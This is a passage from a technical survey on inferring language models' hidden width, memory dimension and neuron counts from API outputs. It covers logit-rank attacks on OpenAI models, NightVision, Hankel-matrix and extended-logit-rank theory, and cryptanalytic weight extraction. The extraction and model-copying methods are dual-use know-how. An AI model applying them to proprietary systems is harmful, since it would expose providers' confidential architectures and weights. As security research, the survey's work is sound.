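| LLaMA 7B | All logits | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 |
| LLaMA 65B | All logits | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 |
| OpenAI ada | Some log-probabilities, logit bias | 1,024 | 1,024 |
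| OpenAI babbage | Some log-probabilities, logit bias | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| OpenAI babbage-002 | Some log-probabilities, logit bias | 1,536 | 1,536 |

The other two models were versions of gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI confirmed that all five estimates were exactly right but asked the team not to publish the widths of these two. It had never confirmed any of the sizes before, so this was a fairer test than one on open models. The estimates cost one or two dollars for each of the three smaller models, and $200 and $800 for the larger two.

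GPT-2 Small is the only model in the table with an error above 1. It uses all 768 dimensions, but some so weakly that rounding hides them. To find where these dimensions were lost, the team ran 10,000 queries and computed the singular values of the final hidden vectors. At the default precision, these vectors varied in only 757 directions, so the other 11 were already missing before the last multiplication.

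The estimate of 757 is therefore a valid lower bound on the width of 768. It may even be more useful than the true width for judging how many dimensions noticeably affect the model's behaviour, though a dimension with a small singular value might still matter a great deal for a few rare prompts.

Finlayson and colleagues measured gpt-3.5-turbo at about the same time, with the same kind of access. They first tested their method on open Pythia models with widths from 512 to 1,024, and the singular values fell sharply exactly at each model's width. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they collected nearly 6,000 sets of outputs and found the drop between positions 4,600 and 4,650.

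They treat this range as an upper limit because corrupted outputs add dimensions. They guess that the true width is 4,096 because widths are customarily powers of two. This is weak evidence, since the widths of babbage-002 (1,536) and GPT-2 XL (1,600) are not powers of two.

A provider could also raise the rank on purpose. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look like a model of width 1,024 by appending 256 columns to W and 256 random numbers to the hidden vector. They kept the added columns weak enough that the model's predictions barely changed. The rank correctly counts the inner dimension of this altered model, but 256 of the 1,024 dimensions carry only noise. The rank is therefore a lower bound on the number of useful dimensions only if the provider has not added any as a disguise. A provider could instead insert a nonlinear step into a larger final layer, which would remove the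 low rank but make the model more expensive to run.

### Access to scores in 2026

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues told them about the results. According to a user's post in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, after early March 2024 the logit-bias setting still influenced which token the model chose but no longer changed the log-probabilities that the interface returned. The 2024 measurements depended on the setting changing those log-probabilities.

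OpenAI's current developer reference page, *Create chat completion*, still lists both features. It gives a limit of 20 log-probabilities per position and notes that support differs between models, particularly for newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message saying that log-probabilities are not available for reasoning models. Google has gone further with its recent models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on the company's developer forum, the user J_Kvt asked why these models returned no log-probabilities and was told that the 3.X models no longer return them and that this is intended.

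Other providers are more open. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tested the models available through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, and found that 23 percent of the reachable endpoints returned 5 to 20 log-probabilities per token. These included all available xAI models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and many open models. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) also found that commercial interfaces often return 20 or fewer.

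Twenty log-probabilities per prompt are far too few to measure a width of several thousand directly. The 20 most likely tokens also usually differ between prompts, so most of the table would be empty.

The scores also fluctuate between identical requests. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the same one-letter prompt repeatedly for two weeks and received slightly different log-probabilities each time. They attribute such changes to the other requests that a provider processes in the same batch and to differences between machines.

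Fluctuations in the hidden vector can raise the rank above d if the investigator combines scores from many requests to fill one column of the table. The column's entries then come from slightly different hidden vectors, and no single vector reproduces them all, so the fluctuations act as noise. If one request returns the whole column, the column still equals W times some hidden vector, and the rank stays at most d.

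### NightVision

NightVision, which Ellis and colleagues published in July 2026, uses only the log-probability of each token the model produces. It needs neither logit bias nor a list of likely tokens. Some of the newest models, such as the Gemini 3.X models, do not return even these log-probabilities, so the method would not work on them.

The team tested the method on 32 open models that they ran themselves, after choosing its settings on seven others. The 32 models had 135 million to 30 billion parameters and widths from 576 to 4,096. The mean relative error of the estimated width was 23 percent. The estimate was exact for 4 models and within 10 percent for another 8. The worst estimates were off by 49 to 64 percent.

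The error was only 9 percent for mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their parameters for each token. Ellis and colleagues suggest that this design makes the hidden dimensions show up sooner. But all the mixture-of-experts models in the test had widths of 2,048 or less, and smaller widths are easier to measure with any design. Among the larger models, from dense models with 4 billion parameters to mixture-of-experts models with 30 billion, the average error was about 40 percent.

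These results required a very large number of samples because the scores were collected one token at a time. If all tokens were equally likely, the number of samples would grow roughly as v · D · log D, where v is the size of the vocabulary and D is the number of prompts. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 20,000 prompts, that is about 20 billion samples. The largest tests used 20 billion samples, a million for each of 20,000 prompts, or about 800 billion tokens in total.

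The typical budget was around 400 billion tokens, which would cost about $1.2 million at $3 per million input tokens, the GPT-4.1 price that Chauvin and colleagues use. To get within 30 percent of the true width, NightVision needed 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the method of Carlini and colleagues would have needed with logit bias.

### Why an unsaturated spectrum gives a lower bound

Even at the largest budget, some estimates were far too low. The singular values of a complete table of logits fall sharply after position d, but in the tables that Ellis and colleagues collected, the values declined smoothly into the rounding noise. The models ran in a number format with only about three decimal digits of precision, which makes weak dimensions hard to distinguish from that noise. The method therefore uses a bend in the curve instead of a gap to estimate d.

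The bend appears near d only if the spectrum is saturated, meaning that the table has enough prompts and tokens for all d dimensions to stand out from the rounding error. A table with more than d prompts and d tokens can still miss the weakest dimensions. A larger table reveals more of them because each real dimension adds up across more entries, while independent rounding errors partly cancel.

Llama-3.1-8B has a width of 4,096. At the largest budget, the method placed the bend between positions 1,655 and 3,077, so even the top of that range was 25 percent too low. OLMo-3 7B has the same width, but its range was 3,585 to 4,730, which includes the correct width. Ellis and colleagues conclude that the spectrum for Llama-3.1-8B had not yet saturated and that a larger budget would be needed.

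A bend at 3,000 in one such spectrum could mean that the model's width is 3,000, or that the model is wider and the data are incomplete. Repeating the estimate with more data helps distinguish the two. If the estimate keeps rising, an investigator can report only that the width is at least about 3,000, and this bound assumes that the method has not counted noise as signal.

The method's last step rounds the estimate up to a multiple of 128, which can push it above the true width. Most widths are multiples of 128, so rounding often corrects a small shortfall. But the smallest model in the test has a width of 576, and an estimate of exactly 576 would become 640. The extra dimension from log-probabilities could have a similar effect. NightVision does not centre them, so an estimate of 4,097 would become 4,224. An investigator who wants a lower bound should use the unrounded estimate.

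### Depth and parameter count

NightVision also estimates a model's number of layers and its total number of parameters, but it gets these from response times, not from a rank. For long prompts, the time before the first token appears is roughly

T = α + β · L · ℓ² · d,

where L is the number of layers, ℓ is the length of the prompt, and α and β are constants that the team fitted on open models of known size. The estimated width and the measured times then give L. To get the parameter count, the team combined the width and the number of layers with the proportions of a typical LLaMA-style model.

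For models with at least 3 billion parameters, both estimates had a mean error of about 53 percent, even when the team supplied an accurate width. For smaller models the error was often above 100 percent, probably because overhead takes up more of the response time. The method can also be inaccurate for models with an unusual design. The Qwen3.5 models, for example, needed different constants because they replace some of their attention layers with a type whose computation does not grow with the square of the prompt length.

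## Memory dimensions from sequences of outputs

A model's width limits how many numbers it can use to score the next token, but not how much information it must store to predict later ones. Suppose a model reads 100 random bits and then repeats them, with occasional errors. Its centred logits have rank at most 1 because its vocabulary has only two tokens, but it must store all 100 bits to repeat the sequence.

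A matrix can capture this memory if each row stands for a past sequence and each column for a possible continuation, as in the Hankel matrix of a linear system. The matrix's rank is the smallest number of state variables needed by a machine that reads one symbol at a time and updates its state linearly. These state variables are the hidden components in this section. A neural network with the same outputs may use more or fewer state variables.

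### Strings and weighted automata

Let f be a function that assigns a number to every string over a finite alphabet, such as the probability that a model generates that string. The Hankel matrix of f has one row for every string u and one column for every string v. The entry in row u and column v is f(uv), the value of f on u followed by v. The matrix is infinite, so researchers work with finite blocks of it.

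A weighted automaton with r states computes such a function by updating a list of r numbers. It starts with a fixed row vector α, multiplies it by a matrix M_σ whenever it reads the symbol σ, and at the end multiplies the result by a fixed column vector β:

f(σ₁σ₂…σₘ) = α · M_σ₁ · M_σ₂ · … · M_σₘ · β.

Carlyle and Paz (1971) and Fliess (1974) proved that some weighted automaton computes f if and only if the Hankel matrix of f has finite rank. The rank then equals the number of states in the smallest such automaton.

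One half of the proof is the inequality from the first section. Let M_u be the product of the matrices for the symbols in u. Then f(uv) is the product of αM_u, which depends only on the past u, and M_vβ, which depends only on the future v. Both have r entries, so the matrix with entries f(uv) factors with inner dimension r. *Regularity as seen by Alice and Bob* (2026) describes the same condition as a protocol in which Alice sees u, Bob sees v, and each reduces their part to r numbers. The scalar product of the two lists must equal f(uv).

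*Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata* (Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian, 2018) gives formulas for building an automaton from the Hankel matrix. Suppose a block H of rank r factors as PS with inner dimension r, and let H_σ be the block with entries f(uσv). The transition matrix for the symbol σ is then M_σ = P⁺H_σS⁺, where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse. H must have the same rank as the whole Hankel matrix, and every prefix of a string that labels one of its rows must also label a row. Ho and Kalman's algorithm works the same way, but uses one matrix for all time steps instead of one for each symbol.

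For example, let f(w) be the number of times the letter a occurs in w. With the empty string, a and aa as both rows and columns, the block is

```
| 0  1  2 |   | 1  0 |
| 1  2  3 | = | 1  1 | · | 0  1  2 |
| 2  3  4 |   | 1  2 |   | 1  1  1 |
```

Let f(w) be the number of a's in the string w. The Hankel matrix with entries f(uv) has rank 2 because f(uv) = f(u) + f(v), so larger blocks of it don't raise the rank above 2. The smallest automaton stores the constant 1 and the running count, and adds the constant to the count whenever it reads an a. A network with a million neurons that counts perfectly has the same Hankel matrix and therefore the same rank.

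### Hidden Markov models and the probability clock

A hidden Markov model with n states is a weighted automaton whose weights are probabilities. After each symbol, its vector holds, for each hidden state, the probability that the model has produced the text so far and is now in that state. The rank of the Hankel matrix is therefore at most n. The rank can be lower than n because a weighted automaton can use negative weights, which a hidden Markov model cannot.

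Jaeger (2000), in *Observable operator models for discrete stochastic time series*, describes an extreme case called the probability clock. It produces a random string of a's and b's from a state of three numbers, which starts at (0.75, 0, 0.25). Each b returns the state to the start. Each a halves all three numbers and rotates the second and third by an angle of 1 radian. The probability that the first t letters are all a is

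P(aᵗ) = 2⁻ᵗ · (0.75 + 0.25 sin t + 0.25 cos t).

During a long run of a's, the probability that the next letter is also an a goes up and down: 0.55 at the start, then 0.40, 0.31, 0.37, 0.73, 0.79, 0.60 and so on. A full cycle takes 2π (about 6.28) steps.

The Hankel matrix of the clock has rank 3, but no hidden Markov model with finitely many states produces the same probabilities. Such a model exists only if the clock's possible states fit inside a cone that has finitely many edges and that every update maps into itself. The update for the output a rotates the cone by 1 radian. Because π is irrational, repeating this rotation never adds up to a whole number of turns. Only a round cone can then map into itself, and a round cone has infinitely many edges.

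If the angle is instead one thousandth of a full turn, the rank is still 3. A finite hidden Markov model then exists, but it needs at least 1,000 states. (The original starting state gives negative probabilities for some angles. Jaeger (2012), in *An improved probability clock*, replaces it with (0.9, 0, 0.1), which works for every angle.)

The rank is thus a lower bound on the number of hidden Markov states, though it can be far below that number. For neural networks, the rank may describe the memory better than the number of hidden Markov states. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained transformers and recurrent networks on three random processes, two of which have a low-dimensional linear model but no finite hidden Markov model. In each case, a fixed linear map plus a constant converted the network's activations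 into the state of the low-dimensional model. The fit was much worse for untrained networks.

### Networks with fewer dimensions than the rank

For a nonlinear network, the rank can exceed the number of state variables, so it is not even a lower bound on that number. Suppose a network keeps a single number c, the count of a's so far, and outputs 1/(1 + c). For a string of i a's followed by j more, the output is 1/(1 + i + j). These entries form the Hilbert matrix, which has full rank at every size, so the Hankel matrix has infinite rank although the network has one state variable. If the output were c² instead, the rank would be 3, because (i + j)² = i² + 2ij + j². As with z and z² in the section on nonlinear relations, the rank counts functions of the hidden variable.

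The same thing happens in trained networks. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five independent random processes in parallel and combined their outputs at each step into one token. Each process has a three-dimensional linear model. The probability of a sequence of tokens is the product of five probabilities, one for each process, so the dimensions multiply, and a linear model of the whole sequence needs 3⁵ = 243 dimensions. Because probabilities add up to 1, its state varies in 242 directions. A nonlinear network can track each process separately, which takes two numbers per process, or ten in total.

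The transformers learned the smaller representation. In a network of width 120, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the activations, while the joint representation would have needed 135 to account for the same share. The remaining 5 percent could include further dimensions, but a vector with 120 entries cannot vary in all 242 directions of the joint representation. Networks of width 480, which had room for the joint representation, gave similar results. Taking the rank of 243 as a lower bound on the width of the smaller network would therefore give a figure about twice the true width.

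Shai and colleagues also replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes the ten-number summary lose information. The networks still began with about ten dimensions. With enough noise, they added more later in training.

A much weaker bound holds for any recurrent network. The network's future outputs depend on the past only through its current state, so the Hankel matrix cannot have more distinct rows than the network has states. A rank of 243 therefore implies at least 243 different states, which a single 16-bit activation can provide.

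Ayache and colleagues extracted weighted automata from black-box recurrent networks using only queries. The networks had learned 48 tasks from a machine-learning competition, whose strings came from probabilistic automata and hidden Markov models with 6 to 73 states. The team filled a block of the Hankel matrix with each network's outputs, built automata of ranks 1 to 100, and compared their predictions with those of the network and the model that had generated the strings. Most of the automata predicted nearly as well as the network.

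But the rank that gave the best predictions was a poor guide to the number of states. For a task with 69 states, the automaton with the best predictions on the test strings had rank 11. For a task with 25 states, it had rank 71. The rank can be lower than the number of states even with perfect data, but an exact copy of a 25-state model would have rank 25 at most. The network had learned only an approximation, and automata of many different ranks fitted the network almost equally well.

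### The extended logit matrix

Golowich and colleagues applied the idea of pasts and futures to the logits of language models. In their extended logit matrix, each row corresponds to a history h (the text so far) and each column to a pair (f, z), where f is a future (a possible continuation) and z is a token that might follow it. The entry is the centred logit of z after h followed by f.

If the only future is the empty string, the extended table is the table of next-token logits from the previous section, whose rank is at most the width. Longer futures can raise the rank far above the width. In the model that repeats 100 bits, the logits for the k-th repeated bit are plus or minus a constant, depending on the k-th bit of the history. The columns for different k are linearly independent, so the extended rank is 100 although the next-token rank is 1. A next-token rank of 1 puts no limit on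 the extended rank, because the single number that sets the logits can depend on the history h and the future f in any way.

The extended rank also has an exact interpretation. Consider a machine with a state x of d numbers that generates sequences of length T. At step t it does the following:

1. It computes the logits B_t x and converts them into probabilities.
2. It samples a token z from these probabilities.
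3. It replaces x with A_{z,t} x, where the matrix A_{z,t} depends on the token and the position.

This is a time-varying version of the input switched affine network, a recurrent design from 2017. Golowich and colleagues proved that such a network can exactly reproduce a language model if and only if the extended logit matrix has rank at most d for every way of splitting the sequence into history and future. Exact reproduction implies the rank bound by a factorisation, as with weighted automata, because the logit of z after h and f is the product of the state after h and a row vector that depends only on f and z.

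The theorem lets the matrices change with position. Golowich and colleagues show that a machine with fixed matrices can do the same job, but their construction uses T · d dimensions, which is 1,000 times d for a text of 1,000 tokens.

### Logits and probabilities measure different machines

A weighted automaton updates its state in the same linear way, but it outputs probabilities instead of logits, which can greatly change the rank. In the model that repeats 100 bits, the probability of a repetition is a product of 100 factors, one for each bit. The table of these probabilities, with a row for each possible original and a column for each possible repetition, has full rank, 2¹⁰⁰. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the extended logit matrix has rank only 100.

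Shai and colleagues' five processes, which have 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 possible outputs at each step, show the same effect. Each token's logit is a sum of five terms, one per process, so the centred next-token logits have rank at most 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 12. But the rank of the probabilities is a product and can reach 243.

The logits can also have the higher rank. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. One coin lands heads with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3. The Hankel matrix of the probabilities has rank 2, one for each coin. After n heads in a row, the centred logit of another head is

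½ log( (2 · 2ⁿ + 1) / (2ⁿ + 2) ).

For n of 2 or more, this expands into a constant plus infinitely many different exponentials in n, and each adds one to the rank. The extended logit matrix therefore has infinite rank if the sequences can be arbitrarily long. Neither rank bounds the other, so anyone reporting a dimension has to state which of the two machines it describes.

### A spectrum without a gap

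Jaeger expected most real systems to have very many or infinitely many dimensions. The practical task is then to decide how many of them stand out from the estimation error. The language models that Golowich and colleagues measured fit this description.

The largest matrices used about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from Wikipedia text. Each history was the beginning of a short excerpt, and each future was the end of a different one, so most of the combined texts join unrelated passages. With a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens, the full matrix would have had 10¹³ entries. The team therefore kept only the 50 most likely tokens for each future, which left about 500,000 columns. Results were similar with 200 tokens per future, with random tokens, and with excerpts from code, mathematics, scientific papers and web pages.

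The singular values followed a power law, σ_i ≈ C · i^(−α). The exponent α was about 0.536 for OLMo-7b and also slightly above one half for most of the other trained models. It was about 0.374 for OLMo-1b before training.

The threshold is one half because the squared singular values, which fall as i^(−2α), add up to the sum of the matrix's squared entries. If α is above one half, this sum converges as the matrix grows, so a fixed number of dimensions can capture any given share of it. If α is below one half, the sum diverges, and the number of dimensions needed for a close approximation grows in proportion to the size of the matrix.

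A power law has no gap at which to stop counting. The ratio of the i-th singular value to the next is (1 + 1/i)^α. For α = 0.536, this ratio is 1.45 at the first position and 1.005 at the hundredth, and it approaches 1 after that. The largest-gap rule would therefore give a rank of 1 for every model with such a spectrum. The table shows how many dimensions a pure power law with this exponent would require at different levels of error. The error is the sum of the squared singular values left out, as a share of the total.

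| Squared error allowed | Matrix with 10,000 rows | Infinite matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 30 | about 8,600 |
| 25% | about 420 | about 130 million |
| 10% | about 2,600 | about 4 × 10¹³ |
| 1% | about 8,700 | about 3 × 10²⁷ |

Golowich and colleagues measure relative error in the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. A 10 percent error in this norm is a 1 percent squared error, which corresponds to the last row of the table. They are right that a constant rank is enough for a matrix of any size, but the constant can be enormous. OLMo-7b has about 7 billion parameters, so a dimension of 10¹³ or 10²⁷ cannot be a count of its internal parts.

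The extrapolation is also very sensitive to the exponent. For a squared error of 10 percent, an exponent of 0.55 would give about 6 × 10⁹ dimensions and an exponent of 0.52 about 6 × 10²⁴. The team found that the fitted exponent tends to fall slightly as the matrices grow. If it eventually fell below one half, no finite number of dimensions would be enough. Their fit leaves out the largest singular value. If that value lies well above the curve, it accounts for more of the matrix than was assumed for the table, so fewer dimensions are needed.

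Low-rank approximations look better when judged by their predictions. The team replaced the logits with approximations of rank 5 to 500 and computed the average KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, over the 50 retained tokens. This error also fell roughly as a power law, and the curve hardly changed for matrices with up to 16 times fewer entries. The average KL divergence is at most half the squared logit error, summed over the tokens and averaged over pairs of history and future. It can be much smaller, because a wrong logit for an improbable token barely affects the probabilities. An approximation of modest rank can therefore predict well even when a large share of the squared logit error remains. But the KL curve has no gap either, so the analyst still has to choose an acceptable error to determine a rank.

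The strongest dimensions may also reflect the language more than the network. Golowich and colleagues compared OLMo, Llama, Gemma and Mamba models, the last of which is not a transformer, on the same histories and futures. The leading dimensions of every pair of trained models overlapped far more than random ones would. The overlap was much weaker when one model was untrained. Networks with different internal parts had thus learned similar relations between texts, which makes it harder to attribute a dimension to any particular component.

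### Learning a model from its logits

A low extended rank makes a model easier to copy. If the rank is d, the rows of d suitable histories determine all the other rows. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (December 2025) proved in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* that an algorithm can use this to copy a model even when the rank is only approximately low. The algorithm chooses texts and queries the model's logits after each one. Its running time grows polynomially with the rank, the vocabulary size and the length of the text, and it produces a model with nearly the same distribution over texts.

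The algorithm needs queries because samples of text may not be enough, even at rank 2. A model of that rank can produce random bits and then a final bit that usually shows correctly whether a secret subset of them contains an odd number of ones. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can learn this rule from samples.

The team demonstrated a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a small model that writes children's stories. The resulting rank-4,000 model wrote clumsy but readable sentences.

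The theorem requires the approximation error to fall with the rank d as 1/d^C, for a sufficiently large constant C. The team measured the error for OLMo2-1b, using 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures of up to 20 tokens. The average absolute error of the logits fell only as about 1/d^0.1. At that rate, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many dimensions, so the theorem's guarantee does not yet apply to this model.

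## Counting the neurons of a shallow network

In a nonlinear network, the rank of a Hankel matrix can exceed the number of state variables. This section instead counts the hidden neurons of a network with one hidden layer. An investigator can use the network's derivatives to build a matrix whose rank never exceeds the number of these neurons, however nonlinear they are.

### The span of the second derivatives

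Let a network with d numerical inputs and h hidden neurons compute

f(x) = a₁ g(w₁·x) + a₂ g(w₂·x) + … + a_h g(w_h·x).

Here x is the list of inputs, w_i contains the input weights of neuron i, a_i is its output weight, and g is a smooth function such as tanh. By the chain rule, differentiating g(w·x) with respect to inputs j and k gives g″(w·x) times the product of weights j and k. That product is the entry in row j and column k of the matrix wwᵀ. The Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of f, is therefore

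∇²f(x) = Σ a_i g″(w_i·x) · w_i w_iᵀ.

The input x affects only the coefficients, so every Hessian is a weighted sum of the same h matrices. (These are derivatives of an output with respect to the inputs, unlike the second derivatives of a log density in the section on nonlinear relations.)

Now compute the Hessian at many inputs and write the entries of each one as a column of a matrix. This matrix is a product with inner dimension h: the left factor contains the entries of the matrices w_i w_iᵀ, and the right factor contains the coefficients. Its rank is at most h. A Hessian is symmetric, so it has only d(d+1)/2 distinct entries, and

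rank ≤ min( h, d(d+1)/2 ).

For almost all weights the two sides are equal, provided that the coefficients of different neurons vary independently. They do not vary independently if g(t) = t², because g″ is then constant, so every Hessian is the same and the rank is 1 for any number of neurons. The investigator does not need to know g, and adding a bias inside it or using a different g for each neuron changes only the coefficients.

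### Four neurons with two inputs

With two inputs, the ceiling is 3. Suppose the network has four neurons with the weight vectors (p, q) below. The table lists the products of weights that appear in the second and third derivatives.

| Neuron | (p, q) | p², pq, q² | p³, p²q, pq², q³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
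| 4 | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4, 8 |

The second-order products of neuron 4 equal twice those of neuron 3, minus those of neuron 1, plus twice those of neuron 2. The Hessians therefore have rank 3, and an investigator using them would count only three of the four neurons. The third-order products are linearly independent, because only neurons 3 and 4 have nonzero middle entries, and those entries, (1, 1) and (2, 4), are not multiples of each other. An investigator would therefore find all four neurons from third derivatives, but only two from first derivatives.

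In general, the ceiling for derivatives of order k is the number of distinct products of k weights.

| Inputs | First derivatives | Second derivatives | Third derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 50 | 50 | 1,275 | 22,100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500,500 | 167,167,000 |

Higher orders cannot separate neurons with parallel weight vectors. At every order, a neuron with weights (2, 0) gives the same products as neuron 1 apart from a constant factor. The rank therefore counts distinct weight directions, with opposite vectors counted as one direction. Nearly parallel vectors are also hard to tell apart. If two unit vectors are one degree apart, their matrices wwᵀ each have size 1 but differ by only about 0.025.

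### Estimating derivatives from queries

An investigator without access to the derivatives can estimate them from differences between outputs. For the second derivative with respect to input j, the usual formula is

( f(x + εe_j) − 2f(x) + f(x − εe_j) ) / ε²,

where ε is a small step and e_j changes only input j. A mixed derivative uses four queries around x. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, calculate that a full Hessian takes 2d² + 1 queries, or 8,193 for 64 inputs. For derivatives of order k, the number of queries grows as dᵏ.

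The formula ignores higher-order terms, which adds an error proportional to ε², and it divides any error in the outputs by ε², or by εᵏ for a derivative of order k. A step of 0.01 magnifies output errors roughly 100 times in a first derivative, 10,000 times in a second and a million times in a third. A larger step magnifies them less but increases the error from the ignored terms. If the outputs have errors of about 0.000001, the best step for each order gives errors of around 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.004 in the first, second and third derivatives, ignoring constant factors.

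Hasan and Vassilev tested this trade-off by rounding a network's outputs to four decimals. This rounding can change an estimated second derivative by up to 2 with a step of 0.01, but by only about 0.002 with a step of 0.3. Switching to the larger step raised the average alignment between the recovered and true weight directions from 0.33 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect.

### Recovering individual neurons

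Most work on these derivatives aims to recover the weights, which is harder than counting the neurons. An algorithm finds the span of the Hessians, then searches it for matrices of rank 1. Well below the ceiling, these are typically only the multiples of the matrices w_i w_iᵀ, and each one gives a weight vector up to its length and sign. At the ceiling, the span contains every symmetric matrix, so the search cannot distinguish a neuron's weight vector from any other direction.

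Fornasier, Vybíral and Daubechies (2018), in *Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Shallow Neural Networks by Fewest Samples*, proved that this approach works for networks with at most d neurons and linearly independent weight vectors. If h is unknown, they find it from a matrix of first derivatives at many random inputs. With high probability, the matrix's singular values have a gap after position h if the step is small enough. Their guarantee assumes exact outputs, and they note that it would need significant changes to handle noise.

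Methods that use second derivatives can work on networks with many more neurons than inputs. Fornasier, Klock and colleagues (2022), in *Finite Sample Identification of Wide Shallow Neural Networks with Biases*, proved that an algorithm recovers all weights and biases of a network with h neurons and d inputs if h·log²h is at most a constant times d². The theorem assumes random weight directions, small biases, noiseless queries and Hessians that vary enough to separate the neurons. In their largest test, a tanh network with 50 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the algorithm found the weights in under two minutes. Training a second network to imitate the first did not recover them.

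This test used about 3,900 Hessians at 2d² + 1 queries each, or roughly 20 million queries. The algorithm also took the number of neurons, h, as given. Under the theorem's assumptions, the exact Hessians have rank h, so h should be recoverable from their singular values. But the algorithm recovered 1,000 neurons after receiving that number, so the test is only indirect evidence that the neurons can be counted this way.

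Hasan and Vassilev applied the method to transformers, whose feed-forward blocks have the same form as f but many outputs. They trained small image classifiers whose blocks had 64 inputs, 128 neurons and 64 outputs. Using 8,193 queries around a single input, they recovered 87 percent of the weight directions with the smooth activation function GELU and 91 percent with SiLU, which is also smooth, in both cases with an alignment of at least 0.9. They queried the block directly and saw its raw outputs, which is far more access than a text interface gives.

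They also assumed that the attacker knows the number of neurons. Their attack fits 16 combinations of the outputs' Hessians with 128 rank-one matrices, so it does not count neurons from the rank of the Hessians. A good fit is weak evidence that the assumed number is right. With only four combinations, the fit reproduced the measured Hessians well, but none of the recovered directions reached an alignment of 0.9.

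Counting these neurons by rank would take more queries. One input gives at most 64 independent Hessians, one per output, which is too few to count 128 neurons. Three inputs would give 192 Hessians for 24,579 queries. If their rank stopped at 128, the count would be 128 neurons, provided the outputs were precise enough to show every neuron.

Many language models use gated neurons, which the attack does not cover. A gated neuron multiplies g(w·x) by a second weighted sum, v·x. Its Hessian is a combination of two matrices, wwᵀ and wvᵀ + vwᵀ, so h gated neurons can produce a rank of up to 2h. The number of gated neurons is still at least half the rank.

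### More than one hidden layer

With a second hidden layer, the rank of the Hessians can exceed the number of neurons. In *Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Two Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Fornasier, Klock and Rauchensteiner (2019) studied networks with m₀ neurons in the first layer and m₁ in the second, where m₁ ≤ m₀ ≤ d. They showed that each Hessian is a combination of m₀ + m₁ rank-one matrices, one per neuron. The first-layer matrices are the same at every input, but the second-layer matrices vary because the input determines how strongly each first-layer neuron responds to small changes.

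The span over all inputs can therefore have up to m₀(m₀+1)/2 dimensions. With ten neurons in the first layer and five in the second, the limit is 55 dimensions for 15 neurons. Near a fixed input, the second-layer matrices change little, so the Hessians lie close to a space with m₀ + m₁ dimensions. The algorithm samples inputs around zero and keeps that many singular vectors, which again requires knowing the number of neurons. Sampling closer to zero brings the Hessians closer to this space, but it also makes them almost identical, which shrinks the differences that separate the neurons.

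Fiedler, Fornasier and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Recovery of Entangled Weights*, extended the method to deeper networks whose layers narrow towards the output. They recover mixtures of the weights of successive layers, but need to know which mixture belongs to which layer before they can reconstruct the network. They also describe an earlier proof by Fefferman that the outputs of a deep network determine its architecture and weights under general conditions, though it requires exact outputs for all possible inputs. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) proves that finitely many inputs are enough to identify several kinds of network, and that far fewer suffice if the investigator can also see the hidden layers.

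### Counting kinks in ReLU networks

The ReLU function, max(0, t), is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at t = 0, where it does not exist. As Fiedler and colleagues point out, the Hessian of a ReLU network is therefore zero at almost every input, and the span of the Hessians contains no information. A difference formula can give a nonzero value if its step crosses the point where a neuron switches on, but that value depends on the size and position of the step.

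These switching points, or kinks, can be counted instead. Neuron i switches where w_i·x plus its bias equals zero. In a network with one hidden layer, a straight line through the input space crosses each such boundary once, unless it runs parallel to it. Take the four neurons from the table, give each an output weight of 1 and no bias, and follow the line x = (t, 1 − 3t):

| Range of t | below 0 | 0 to 1/3 | 1/3 to 2/5 | 2/5 to 1/2 | above 1/2 |
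|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the output | −10 | −9 | −6 | −1 | 1 |

The slope changes four times, once for each neuron. Unlike a rank, this count has no ceiling set by the number of inputs.

In a network with one hidden layer, the number of kinks along a line is a lower bound on the number of neurons. The count can be too low if two neurons share a boundary, if two kinks are too close together to separate, or if a kink lies outside the range of permitted inputs. In deeper networks, the count can also be too high. For example, a second-layer neuron that computes max(0, |t| − 1) has kinks at −1 and 1. An investigator then has to work out which kinks belong to the same neuron.

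*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) used queries at the kinks to recover the parameters of ReLU networks almost to machine precision. In slides about this work, Carlini and colleagues limit the result to small, fully connected networks with a few layers, double-precision arithmetic and fully precise inputs and outputs.

*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) needs less information than earlier attacks, using only the classifier's output label. It finds points where the border between two labels bends because a neuron switches on or off, and groups those points by neuron. On a network with four hidden layers of 64 neurons, it recovered the weights, up to scale, of 154 of the 256 hidden neurons, made up of all 128 in the first two layers and 26 in the third. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural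 Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) extend parameter recovery beyond ReLU and conclude that smooth activation functions do not effectively protect a network.

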